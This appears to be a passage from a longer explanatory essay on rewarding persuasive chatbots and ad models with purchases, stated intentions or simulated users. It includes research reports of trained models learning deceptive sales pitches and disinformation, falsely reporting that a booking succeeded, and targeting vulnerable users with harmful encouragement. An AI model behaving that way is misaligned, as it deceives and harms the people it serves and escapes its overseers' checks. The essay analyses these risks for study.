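People can pay after seeing a message that had no effect on their decision. Suppose 1,000 visitors reach a newspaper's chatbot from the price list and 20% of them would subscribe anyway, while 9,000 arrive from articles and 2% would. A chatbot that learns to make its pitch only to the first group will record a conversion rate of 20% without persuading anyone. Subtracting the subscription rate of a control group that came from the same page but saw no pitch would reduce the chatbot's credit to zero.

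The advertising systems avoid much of this problem when they train the model that writes the ads. Meta compared texts for the same ad. Baidu's model writes five ads for the same search, and training favours those that score above the average of the five. A searcher who is eager to buy raises all five scores, which doesn't change which ads are favoured. A chatbot that learns from whole conversations lacks this protection by default, since each visitor has only one conversation.

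Differences between readers can be large compared with differences in wording. Jung and An trained a model to pick which of several news articles a reader had clicked. Guessing would have been right 21.8% of the time, while the model was right 28.9% of the time from the text alone and 38.2% when it also had the reader's history. A system that can choose both its audience and its words may therefore increase its reward more easily through its choice of audience.

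### What advertising in ChatGPT optimises

OpenAI's ChatGPT now carries targeted advertising. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below the assistant's answers. The system selects them using the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, information from the user's wider activity in ChatGPT. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that these ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and that most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or outcomes.

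OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains that an advertiser can choose a purchase, a sign-up or another standard event as the goal, and then pay by view or by click. The choices in late 2026 are:

| Goal | What the system tries to get | What the advertiser pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Broad reach | Views |
| Clicks | Clicks | Valid clicks |
| Conversions, billed by click | Conversions that follow a click | Valid clicks |
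| Conversions, billed by view | Conversions that follow a click or only a view | Views |

Advertisers state the most they would bid for a conversion, and the system combines this with the predicted chance of a conversion to set a bid in the auction. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to predict purchases well, even though it never charges advertisers per conversion.

It makes sense to count purchases by people who saw an ad but didn't click it, because people do return later to buy things they saw. But this also makes it easier to credit an ad with a sale it did not cause. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to clean a particular coffee machine may already have decided to buy another from the same maker. OpenAI mentions an online retailer that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. Without a comparison group that did not see the ads, we can't tell from such a figure how many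 of the sales the ads caused.

OpenAI chooses which ad to show, but a model can also write the ad. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published in November, cover AI tools that generate and optimise advertisements and can tailor them to the user's conversation. Advertisers can let the tools apply new versions automatically, and are responsible for the accuracy of the claims. If clicks or purchases guide the optimisation, such a tool would serve the same purpose as AdLlama, but with much more information about the reader and without an advertiser approving each text.

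### Can purchases train the assistant itself?

OpenAI's contracts are broad enough to permit training language models on purchase data. Under OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* (2026), advertisers supply data on purchases and other actions for purposes that include the "development, provision, and improvement" of the company's products or services. The terms neither mention training language models nor exclude it. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms*, updated in October 2026, require advertisers to supply their ads and campaign materials for the same purpose. These terms are not evidence that OpenAI has used purchases to train ChatGPT.

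OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, and its account of the principles behind the ads says that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. Either statement would be very hard to reconcile with training the assistant to give answers that lead to more advertised purchases, but not with using the same data to improve the choice of ads.

The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot that an advertiser sponsors. The November terms define a "Business Agent" as a conversational experience with an AI-generated representative of a company. Such an agent openly represents the business, much like the newspaper's chatbot. A promise about ChatGPT's own answers does not settle whether a developer may reward the agent for sales.

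## Can simulated people supply either signal?

Surveying visitors takes time, and waiting to see whether they pay takes longer. Many researchers avoid both by having a second language model play the person being persuaded. The two models can hold thousands of conversations overnight without exposing real visitors to bad pitches. But the chatbot then learns what persuades a model, which helps the newspaper only if people respond the same way.

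### Training against a simulated listener

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained small models to argue for a claim against another model, Qwen2.5 7B, which they had told to start out opposed. After each of the listener's replies, they asked it to rate its agreement with the claim from 0 to 4. They also asked about the opposite claim, because language models sometimes agree with both. The two ratings give a score between 0 and 1:

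$$S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{agreement with the claim} - \text{agreement with its opposite}}{8}.$$

When the score rises, the main reward for that turn is the share of the remaining distance that the listener has moved:

$$r = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{1 - S_{\text{before}}}.$$

When the score falls, the bottom of the fraction is $S_{\text{before}}$ instead.

Suppose the newspaper's chatbot argues that local news is worth paying for. The simulated visitor first rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3, so S = 0.25. After the next reply it rates both 2, so S = 0.5 and the reward is 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.33. The same rise from 0.75 to 1 would earn the full reward of 1. The formula therefore gives a larger reward for fully convincing a listener who nearly agrees than for making an opponent less opposed. Han and colleagues chose it because they expect agreement to be harder to raise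 when it is already high.

They also tried giving the persuader a list of likely objections and a prediction of how strongly the listener held each one. These are the average rises in agreement for a persuader with 3 billion parameters, in points out of 100:

| Listener | Before training | After reinforcement learning | The same, with predicted objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
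| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made this persuader better against two listeners and worse against Phi-4. A second persuader, built on a Llama model, improved against all three, so such losses are not inevitable. But since gains against some simulated listeners can fail to carry over to another, they might not carry over to people either.

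Han and colleagues had experts read 100 conversations and infer the listener's final attitude. The experts matched the model's own rating 78% of the time. This shows that the ratings usually fit what the listener had written, but not that the same arguments would have persuaded a person.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, start from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender chooses what information to reveal to a rational receiver, who then acts. In their training, the receiver's "action" is choosing one of seven stances, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The reward is the number of steps gained on that scale, so it measures simulated opinion, even though the choice of stance is called an action.

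The choice of listener again made a large difference. In three-round conversations, training raised the small persuader's average gain from 0.21 to 0.38 steps against the listener it had trained with. The untrained persuader already gained 1.34 steps against Mistral 7B. Cheng and You also asked 45 people to judge the listener's changes of stance, and they found most of them reasonable in direction and size, though real people may change their minds less reasonably.

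### Reading the listener's probabilities

A simulated listener can also make a final decision, such as accepting or rejecting a proposal, but this gives the persuader little to learn from. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, compared four attempts at each conversation in a simulated environment called PersuArena. If all four earned the same final reward, the model learned nothing from comparing them, which happened in 21% of cases when the researchers rewarded only the end of the conversation.

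They therefore added a reward for every turn. After each reply, they copied the conversation and asked the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the persuader understood its worries. For each question, they took the difference between the probabilities the listener gave to "yes" and "no", without having it write an answer. The turn's reward was half the change in the average of the three differences. They then discarded the copy, so the questions could not influence the rest of the conversation. A survey of people cannot rule out such influence, because asking about an intention can change what people do.

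These probabilities are internal only in that the model never prints the answer. They measure how likely the model is to output "yes", so they are a finely graded version of a simulated person's stated intention.

After training with both the final and turn-by-turn rewards, 52.5% of test conversations ended in full acceptance, compared with 35.8% with the final reward alone and 5.0% before training. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on the turn-by-turn reward, acceptance fell to 30.0%, although the listener's answers had moved just as far in the persuader's favour. Specifying who would do what, and by when, was associated with the largest increase in acceptance but the smallest turn-by-turn reward. Asking open-ended questions about the listener's concerns earned the largest turn-by-turn reward but was not significantly associated with acceptance.

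This looks like the petition experiments, in which help with planning produced more signatures than facts about the issue did. But the resemblance may be partly due to how the researchers instructed the listener. They told it to accept only when the persuader had resolved every meaningful concern, and not to count vague promises, which favours a persuader that gives concrete details.

### What is the simulation imitating?

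Left to their own defaults, simulated listeners may be too rational. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, showed models evidence from historical London trials and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Large models updated their estimates roughly as probability theory requires. People often depart from it, for example by sticking too closely to their first opinion. One way to model this is

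$$\text{new belief} = \chi \times \text{old belief} + (1-\chi) \times \text{rational belief}.$$

If $\chi = 0.5$, a visitor who starts 20% sure that the newspaper is worth its price, and should be 60% sure after seeing the evidence, ends up only 40% sure. Training small persuaders against a mixture of such listeners raised the average belief change by 2.5% to 12% compared with training against rational ones. The researchers measured this improvement on models too.

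Another approach is to check simulated answers against real surveys. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had said how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. The researchers gave a model each respondent's age, income and other details, showed it the same product and asked for a short written answer. They then converted the answer to a five-point rating by measuring how similar it was to reference statements.

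The headline result is 90% agreement, but this is not a correlation of .90. Even two halves of the same survey's respondents rank products somewhat differently by chance, so Maier and colleagues divided one correlation by another:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{correlation between simulated and real averages}}{\text{correlation between two halves of the real respondents}}.$$

If the two halves correlated at .60, for example, 90% agreement would mean a correlation of .54 between simulated and real averages. The result is still strong, because the products' average ratings were all close to 4 out of 5, which made them hard to rank. It may not carry over to other products, since the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys.

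When one of their tests left out the personal details, one model's answers were spread across the five ratings almost exactly as people's were, but its agreement with people on which products they preferred fell from 92% to 50%. A realistic spread of answers can therefore still be a poor reward, because a developer choosing between pitches needs to rank them correctly.

Even a perfect copy of these surveys would reproduce what people say they will buy, including hypothetical bias. If people overstate their intentions more after one pitch than another, an accurate simulation will do the same. It also adds errors of its own. If those errors are unrelated to behaviour, the message-level correlations multiply:

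$$\rho(\text{simulated, behaviour}) = \rho(\text{simulated, stated}) \times \rho(\text{stated, behaviour}).$$

With correlations of .8 and .5, the result is .4. A simulation could do better if its training text taught it something about buying that survey answers leave out, but comparing it with a survey can't show whether it did. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), from a research programme run jointly with a company in this business, makes the same objection and adds that matching people's answers doesn't show that a simulation preserves the gap between intention and behaviour.

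Better models may not solve the problem. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tested 47 language models as survey respondents and found that the newest release in most product lines scored below the one before it. A statistical model fitted to other people's real answers did as well as the best language model. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) also found that polling many models cannot replace polling real people, and that simulations are most reliable when researchers base them on data from the same survey.

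### Comparisons with what people did

A few studies from 2026 compare simulated people with real behaviour. The most relevant to persuasion, *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), checks simulated participants against randomised trials in Sweden and rural Ghana that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. After training on pilot data, models predicted individual decisions only in Sweden, where participants had answered questions about their attitudes to vaccination. A simple regression on the same answers worked about as well. The models could reproduce the vaccination rate without learning how the interventions changed it, and a persuasive chatbot needs to be rewarded for that change.

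Simulated shoppers can be fairly realistic when researchers build them from purchase records. *TwinStore* (2026) compares simulated supermarket trips with the same households' real receipts. The simulations predicted purchases better than a list of the shop's best-sellers, by 2.7 to 3.5 percentage points. After calibration, a classifier could only just tell simulated receipts from real ones, scoring 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. But 73% of what households bought on real trips was something they had bought before. A model can do well by learning such habits without being able to predict how a sales pitch would change them.

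*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated users with real purchase outcomes. The main problem, as its title suggests, is that simulated users don't leave the conversation. A newspaper's visitors can close the chat at any moment, and most will. Training a chatbot on users who always stay would not reward it for keeping its replies short.

### Simulated sales and deception

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what language models learn when they are trained to win over simulated people. Two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates or social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, and each chose one message from the pair. The researchers trained the models to write more like the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback,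 the models also learned to predict the simulated people's reasons.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The table pairs results from the same runs, all with text feedback. "Preferred" is how often the simulated audience chose the trained model's message over the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o flagged a message as misrepresenting the product or spreading disinformation:

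| | Preferred | Flagged before training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six runs, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. The evidence is strongest for Qwen's social media posts, where the rate almost tripled. It is weak for sales, where Llama's 14% rise amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,000. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, the rate it found varied by more than that, from 1.8% to 2.5%.

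How El and Zou described the audience also affected what the models learned. When they replaced the biographies with demographic details such as age and income, the trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

A simulated sale in this study is GPT-4o-mini's prediction of which of two pitches an invented person would prefer, so it is neither a statement nor an act by a real person. The invented person has no money to lose and cannot decline both pitches, so a higher win rate may not mean extra sales. One trained model produced a pitch that described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A real customer might have checked, or returned the case when it arrived. El and Zou suggest that real users' outside knowledge could discourage such made-up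 claims.

In 925 comparisons using one set of pitches, human participants said the trained Llama model's description would make them more likely to buy 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated audience could predict people's stated preference between these two models. It isn't evidence about purchases, because the participants didn't buy anything.

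### Finding the users who can be swayed

In an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users as the reward. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

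In another task, the model acted as a therapist. The researchers made some simulated users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had them reward it for encouraging harmful wishes, such as wanting to take drugs. The rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating everyone else properly.

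Williams and colleagues wrote both the vulnerability and the clues to it into the simulation, so their result cannot establish how many real users would reward such replies or whether a model could identify them. It does show that a model can learn to find and exploit a small group of such users if one exists. They argue that the experiment is relevant even if most of the simulated ratings are unrealistic, because a few real users plausibly give ratings like these. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update trained partly on real users' thumbs-up ratings, but it did not report that the model singled out vulnerable users.

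Simulations are therefore more useful for discovering what a model might learn from a reward than for estimating how often it would use what it learned. The newspaper could train a trial version of its chatbot on simulated visitors, see which tricks it learns, and look for the same tricks in real conversations. It would have to check many conversations, because if 2% of visitors were vulnerable, a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable visitors. General safety tests might not detect the manipulation, because the manipulative models in Williams and colleagues' experiments often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

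## Why is observed behaviour hard to train on, and can stated answers fill the gap?

If simulated visitors cannot stand in for real ones, the newspaper has to observe what real visitors do, and it needs a great many of them. Suppose 2% of visitors subscribe after one pitch and 2.1% after another, a relative improvement of 5%. A common standard for a test is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people who must see each pitch is then roughly

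$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two averages and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome between people. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate $p$ the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the newspaper needs

$$\frac{16 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.001^2} = 313{,}600$$

visitors per pitch. To detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in a rating, it needs $16/0.1^2 = 1{,}600$.

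The contrast between ratings and purchases depends on the two effect sizes, which are only illustrations. The rise from 2% to 2.1% is just 0.007 standard deviations, the unit used for the rating. If the better pitch raised subscriptions by a tenth of a standard deviation, to about 3.4%, roughly 1,600 visitors would be enough for purchases too, but few changes of wording raise sales by 70%. Studying behaviour takes a large sample when the act is rare and its rate differs little between messages, but some behaviour needs only a small one. In the first petition experiment, the AI conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points, and detecting an effect that large takes at most about 250 people per group.

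Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama on clicks instead of purchases because purchases are rarer, so improvements in them take more views to detect. At a click-through rate of 3.1%, detecting a 5% relative improvement takes about 200,000 views per text. If one click in 20 led to a purchase, detecting the same relative improvement in purchases would take about 4.1 million views per text.

Training does not require every comparison to meet this standard, because random errors cancel out over many pairs. If 2,000 visitors see each of the two pitches, the better one comes out ahead about 59% of the time (counting ties as half), and a reward model can learn from enough of these labels. But a newspaper with 100,000 monthly visitors would get only 25 such pairs a month.

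### How noisy are sales?

In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large field experiments in which American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on advertising. The median confidence interval for the return on that spending was over 100 percentage points wide. A campaign that seemed to break even could therefore plausibly have lost half its cost or earned a 50% profit.

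An earlier version of the article, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person. The retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit, so the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales are $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, so even this successful campaign explains only 0.0005% of the variation in sales. An experiment with two million people, half of whom see the ads, will probably detect the effect, but one with 200,000 will miss it 74% of the time.

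That test only distinguishes a good campaign from no campaign. A developer choosing between messages wants to compare two campaigns, such as one that returns 25% and one that breaks even. Sales from these two differ by seven cents per person, and by the formula above, detecting that difference would take about 18 million people per campaign.

Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. A ten-minute conversation might also have a larger effect than a display ad that costs a cent or two. However, selling at a fixed price does little to reduce the noise in the newspaper's revenue data. When 2% of visitors subscribe, the standard deviation of revenue per visitor is seven times the average, compared with about ten times for the retailers.

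The newspaper cannot avoid the cost of an experiment by comparing people who saw an ad with people who did not. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If targeting meant that the people who saw the ad were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times the ad's effect. Even a much smaller difference, such as that between buying rates of 2% and 2.2%, would be 12 times the effect.

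### Platforms that choose who sees which message

Advertising platforms offer experiments with huge samples, but Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that these experiments do not randomise who sees which ad. The platform randomly decides which ad each user is eligible to see. Its targeting algorithm then selects the users in each group that it predicts will respond to that group's ad, so the two ads reach different kinds of people.

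This can make the better ad look worse. In one of their invented examples, the audience consists of "Poets" and "Quants", and the platform shows an ad about numbers mainly to Quants. The lift is the increase in responses that the ad causes:

| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Lift among Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Lift among Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of viewers who are Quants | 42% | 74% |
| Lift among all viewers | 20 | 24 |

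The words ad works better on both groups, but the numbers ad does better overall because more of its viewers are Quants, who respond more to either ad. A larger test would only make the wrong answer more precise. Adding a control group for each ad does not help either, because it correctly measures each ad's effect on its own viewers, but the two ads still have different mixes of viewers.

Braun and Schwartz encountered the problem when testing recruitment ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. That difference is small, but gender is one of the few characteristics the platform reports, and its algorithm uses many others.

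In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured how often the audiences compared in Meta's ad tests differ. Most of them work for Meta and could see the data its algorithm uses. In 181,890 tests of one ad against another, 22% of the differences between audiences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In 3,204 tests of an ad against no ad, 0.16% did. They stress that Meta intends this, because advertisers usually want to know which ad will do better once the algorithm has chosen its audience. But a developer who trains a reward model on the ads' text needs to know how much of the difference in results the text caused.

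Advertisers can reduce the problem by giving both ads identical settings, including where they appear. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests with fully identical settings, but only three of the 181,890 tests met that condition. A search of two years of tests found 17 more. The newspaper can solve the problem more easily on its own website by picking a pitch at random for each visitor and always showing it.

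### Purchases that arrive late

Conversions can come hours or weeks after someone first responds to an ad, as Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*. Until then, a future buyer is recorded as a non-buyer. If half of the newspaper's buyers take more than three days to subscribe, a pitch it introduced three days ago will appear to sell half as well as an equally good one from last month.

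*DMRL* (2026) divides the remedies into methods that correct these premature labels and methods that predict the late outcome from early behaviour. A recent example, *TWICE* (2026), trains its main predictor after a short wait and uses later purchases only to update a separate model of the delay. The simplest version of this idea would double the newspaper's three-day figure, turning 1% into a forecast of 2%.

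Doubling works only if the pitch does not affect the delay. Suppose an invented deadline leaves total subscriptions at 2% but makes 80% of the buyers subscribe within three days. The newspaper sees 1.6%, doubles it to 3.2% and wrongly concludes that the deadline increased subscriptions.

Delay also limits how often a model can learn from its own results. Meta trained AdLlama in a single round on past ads, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that later versions could learn from how the model's own ads perform. A developer could repeat that cycle quickly if it trained on clicks, but at most twice a year if it trained on subscriptions that last six months.

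### Which reply made the sale?

When a conversation with ten replies ends in a single purchase, the purchase doesn't show whether the third reply persuaded the visitor, the seventh nearly drove her away, or she had decided before the chat began. Even for a short ad, Wang and colleagues could apply some penalties to individual words but had to apply the conversion reward to the whole text, because nobody can reliably divide a predicted sale among the ad's words.

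The newspaper could measure the effect of one reply by randomly varying it while the same chatbot writes the rest, but a single reply has a smaller effect than the whole pitch. If a better pitch adds 0.1 percentage points to subscriptions and ten replies contribute equally, each adds 0.01 points. Detecting an effect a tenth the size takes 100 times as many visitors, or about 31 million per version of the reply. Asking the visitor's opinion after every reply would require far fewer visitors, although the questions could change what she does.

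Visitors may also have seen an email, a search ad and a friend's recommendation before they reach the chatbot, so platforms usually credit sales to ads according to a rule. Burtch and colleagues explain that when Meta compares two ads, it counts only outcomes it links directly to seeing the ad, but when it compares an ad with no ad, it counts all conversions in both groups. Only the comparison with no ad measures how many sales the ad added.

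### Turning intentions into expected purchases

The newspaper can collect stated intentions immediately and, if it asks at the right moment, clearly link each one to a single conversation. It can also use them to forecast sales by calibrating them against past purchases.

Sun and Morwitz provide a small example. Of 1,000 American households surveyed in 1989, 95 said they intended to buy a car within a year and 42 of those did. Of the other 905, nine did. The conversion rates are therefore 44% for yes and 1% for no. If 150 households in the next survey of 1,000 said yes, the forecast would be

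$$150 \times 0.442 + 850 \times 0.0099 \approx 75$$

cars, half as many as the answers suggest. Sun and Morwitz used a more elaborate model that also takes account of things like income and occupation. They fitted it to a survey from the previous year, and it forecast 53 purchases for the 1,000 households, against an actual 51. An older method forecast 152.

They also forecast without data on past purchases, by assuming that intentions and purchases correlated at .53, the average in Sheppard and colleagues' review. This still beat the older methods, but they chose to report .53 after finding that it predicted better than the alternatives they tried, which a forecaster would not have known in advance.

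Calibration works only if people who give the same answer keep acting on it at the same rate, and training can change that rate. Suppose the newspaper has the same conversion rates as the car survey, so that 95 of 1,000 visitors say they will subscribe and 51 of the 1,000 actually subscribe. It then rewards its chatbot for calibrated intentions, and the chatbot learns to plead. Now 200 visitors say yes, and the forecast rises to 96 subscriptions. But the additional 105 would otherwise have said no, and they still subscribe at a rate of 1%, so the newspaper still sells 51 subscriptions.

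If the newspaper asks a yes-or-no question and applies the same two conversion rates to every pitch, the pitch with the most yeses always has the highest forecast, so calibration cannot change which pitch ranks first. A scale with more answers lets calibration affect the ranking somewhat, because it can give more weight to steps that matter more for behaviour. The error specific to each message remains, and removing it requires purchase data for the kind of messages the chatbot now writes.

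### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A developer can also combine several early measures, stated or behavioural, into one prediction of a late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) call this prediction a surrogate index in *The Surrogate Index*. For the newspaper, it would work like this:

1. Take past customers and record their early measures $S$, such as whether they subscribed, what they read in the first week and whether they said they planned to stay. Also record their background $X$ and the late outcome $Y$, such as still subscribing after six months.
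2. Fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the rest, $\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s, X=x]$. This is the surrogate index.
3. Randomly assign new visitors to one of two pitches, $W = 0$ or $W = 1$, and collect their early measures.
4. Calculate the index for each new visitor and compare the two groups' averages, without waiting six months.

The key condition, surrogacy, is that once you know a person's early measures and background, learning which pitch they saw tells you nothing more about the late outcome. In symbols,

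$$Y \perp W \mid S, X,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". The method also requires comparability, meaning that the early measures predict the late outcome in the same way for new visitors as for past customers.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme with nine years of data. They hid the late outcomes at one site, Riverside, and predicted them from data on people at three other sites. Six quarters of early data were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the nine-year data. The index can give a more precise estimate than the real outcome because it leaves out later chance events. They acknowledge that nobody can test surrogacy in a new experiment until the late outcomes arrive.

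A persuasive chatbot can easily break the condition. Suppose that 60% of past subscribers stayed for six months, and that the only early measure is whether someone subscribed. One pitch states the renewal price and the other hides it:

| | States the price | Hides the price |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribe | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Predicted to remain after six months | 1.20% | 1.44% |
| Actually remain | 1.20% | 1.08% |

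The index favours the pitch that hides the price, but only 45% of that pitch's subscribers stay, because many cancel when they see the first full bill. Surrogacy fails because, among subscribers, knowing the pitch helps to predict who will stay. The newspaper could repair this by asking new subscribers a week later what they expected to pay, since their stated answers might account for the whole difference in retention between the pitches.

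The index can also fail when a hidden cause affects both early behaviour and the long-term outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For example, keen readers open many articles in their first week and also stay subscribed for longer. An index fitted to past customers would credit a chatbot for getting people to open articles, even if the extra reading did nothing to keep them subscribed. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases with hidden causes.

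Technology companies have used early measures in this way for years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts at a workshop on the subject. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run. The exceptions they listed included changes to pricing and to signals of content quality, which are close to what a sales chatbot might alter. For example, Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, and the largest effects came from switching off the filters against clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

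The experts also generally agreed that an index works only for experiments similar to the ones it came from. One described "metric gaming", in which a company finds that activity after seven days predicts activity after 60, and then sends everyone a notification on day seven. Activity that day rises, but it no longer predicts activity after 60 days. Reinforcement learning on a surrogate index would search for such tricks automatically.

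Tests of the index on ordinary product changes are encouraging. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Netflix's index agreed with the two-month result about 95% of the time, though always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the two-month results was not significant. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also passed on the two-month result. The index missed 35% of the changes that passed on the two-month result.

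An index can also be a better target than raw early revenue. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a policy trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of revenue. A policy trained on the index did about as well as one trained on the real long-term outcome, although Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little statistical power.

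### Making a stated choice binding

A newspaper can also give people a reason to answer truthfully. After the chat, it could offer the visitor a choice between a month's subscription and $5, and tell her that one in 20 visitors, picked at random, will get what they chose. If she picks the subscription only to please the chatbot, she might miss out on $5.

This needs far fewer people than ordinary purchases do, because a larger share of them will choose the subscription. If 30% do, detecting a 5% relative improvement takes about 15,000 visitors per pitch instead of 313,600. The newspaper would carry out about 750 of those choices and spend at most $3,750 if a month's subscription costs it less than $5. It could learn more from each person by asking them to choose between the subscription and several different amounts of money, then carrying out one of those choices at random.

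The measure still differs from a sale. The $5 is a windfall, and people may spend it more freely than their own money. A one-month offer does not show whether they would pay the renewal price. The subscription also comes already set up, which removes the forgetting and delay that prevent many intended purchases. And people sometimes do a researcher a favour even when it costs them a little. But a binding choice can reveal overstatement that a rating misses, as the offer of a dollar did in the ebook experiment.

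### Many biased answers or a few purchases?

Extra visitors reduce noise but not bias, so which signal picks better messages depends on how many visitors the developer has.

To compare them, suppose that 2% of visitors subscribe and that the pitches' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Pitches' average ratings differ by a tenth of the standard deviation between people. The newspaper divides its visitors equally among the pitches it tests, chooses the best number of pitches for each signal, and keeps the winner. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, these are the average gains over a random pitch, in standard deviations of the true effect. The correlations are message-level ones, between precisely measured answers and true effects:

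| Visitors | Purchases | Answers, correlation .25 | Answers, correlation .50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.62 | 0.78 | 1.57 |

With 10,000 visitors, even the weak answers do better than purchases, which are nearly all noise at that scale. With 100,000, purchases do better than the weak answers but not the stronger ones. With a million, purchases narrowly beat both. Sigerson and colleagues similarly point out that, in general, larger experiments can use measures that are less sensitive but closer to the real goal.

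The table is based on an assumption that favours stated answers, which is that their errors stay the same size however many pitches the newspaper chooses among. With a million visitors, the newspaper chooses among about 2,000 pitches, and a single plea among them could undo the gain. Training on purchases becomes practical with fewer visitors if purchases are more common or the pitches differ more. A newspaper with 10,000 visitors a month would need more than eight years to reach the million visitors in the bottom row.

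## Does an observed choice show what the person wanted?

With enough visitors, a newspaper can learn from purchases which pitch sells the most subscriptions. If it only wants to predict or increase sales, behaviour is the better measure because the sale is the outcome it cares about. If it also wants to serve its readers, it needs to know whether the people who subscribed are better off, and their payments are only indirect evidence of that.

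Revealed preference is usually defended on the grounds that people have more at stake in what they choose than in what they say. A visitor who falsely tells a newspaper that she values local reporting loses nothing. If she pays $10 a month for it, she gives up whatever else the money would have bought, so she has a reason to think first. She also knows more about her own life than the newspaper does. Overruling her purchase because of a survey answer would discard the evidence she had more reason to get right.

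This defence is weaker when a persuader is rewarded for a choice it has shaped. If the chatbot falsely tells the visitor that a subscription includes the crossword, her payment shows that she wants a newspaper with a crossword. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a model promoted books that the researchers had picked at random, so readers' own tastes cannot explain why so many people chose them.

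### Choices people would rather not make

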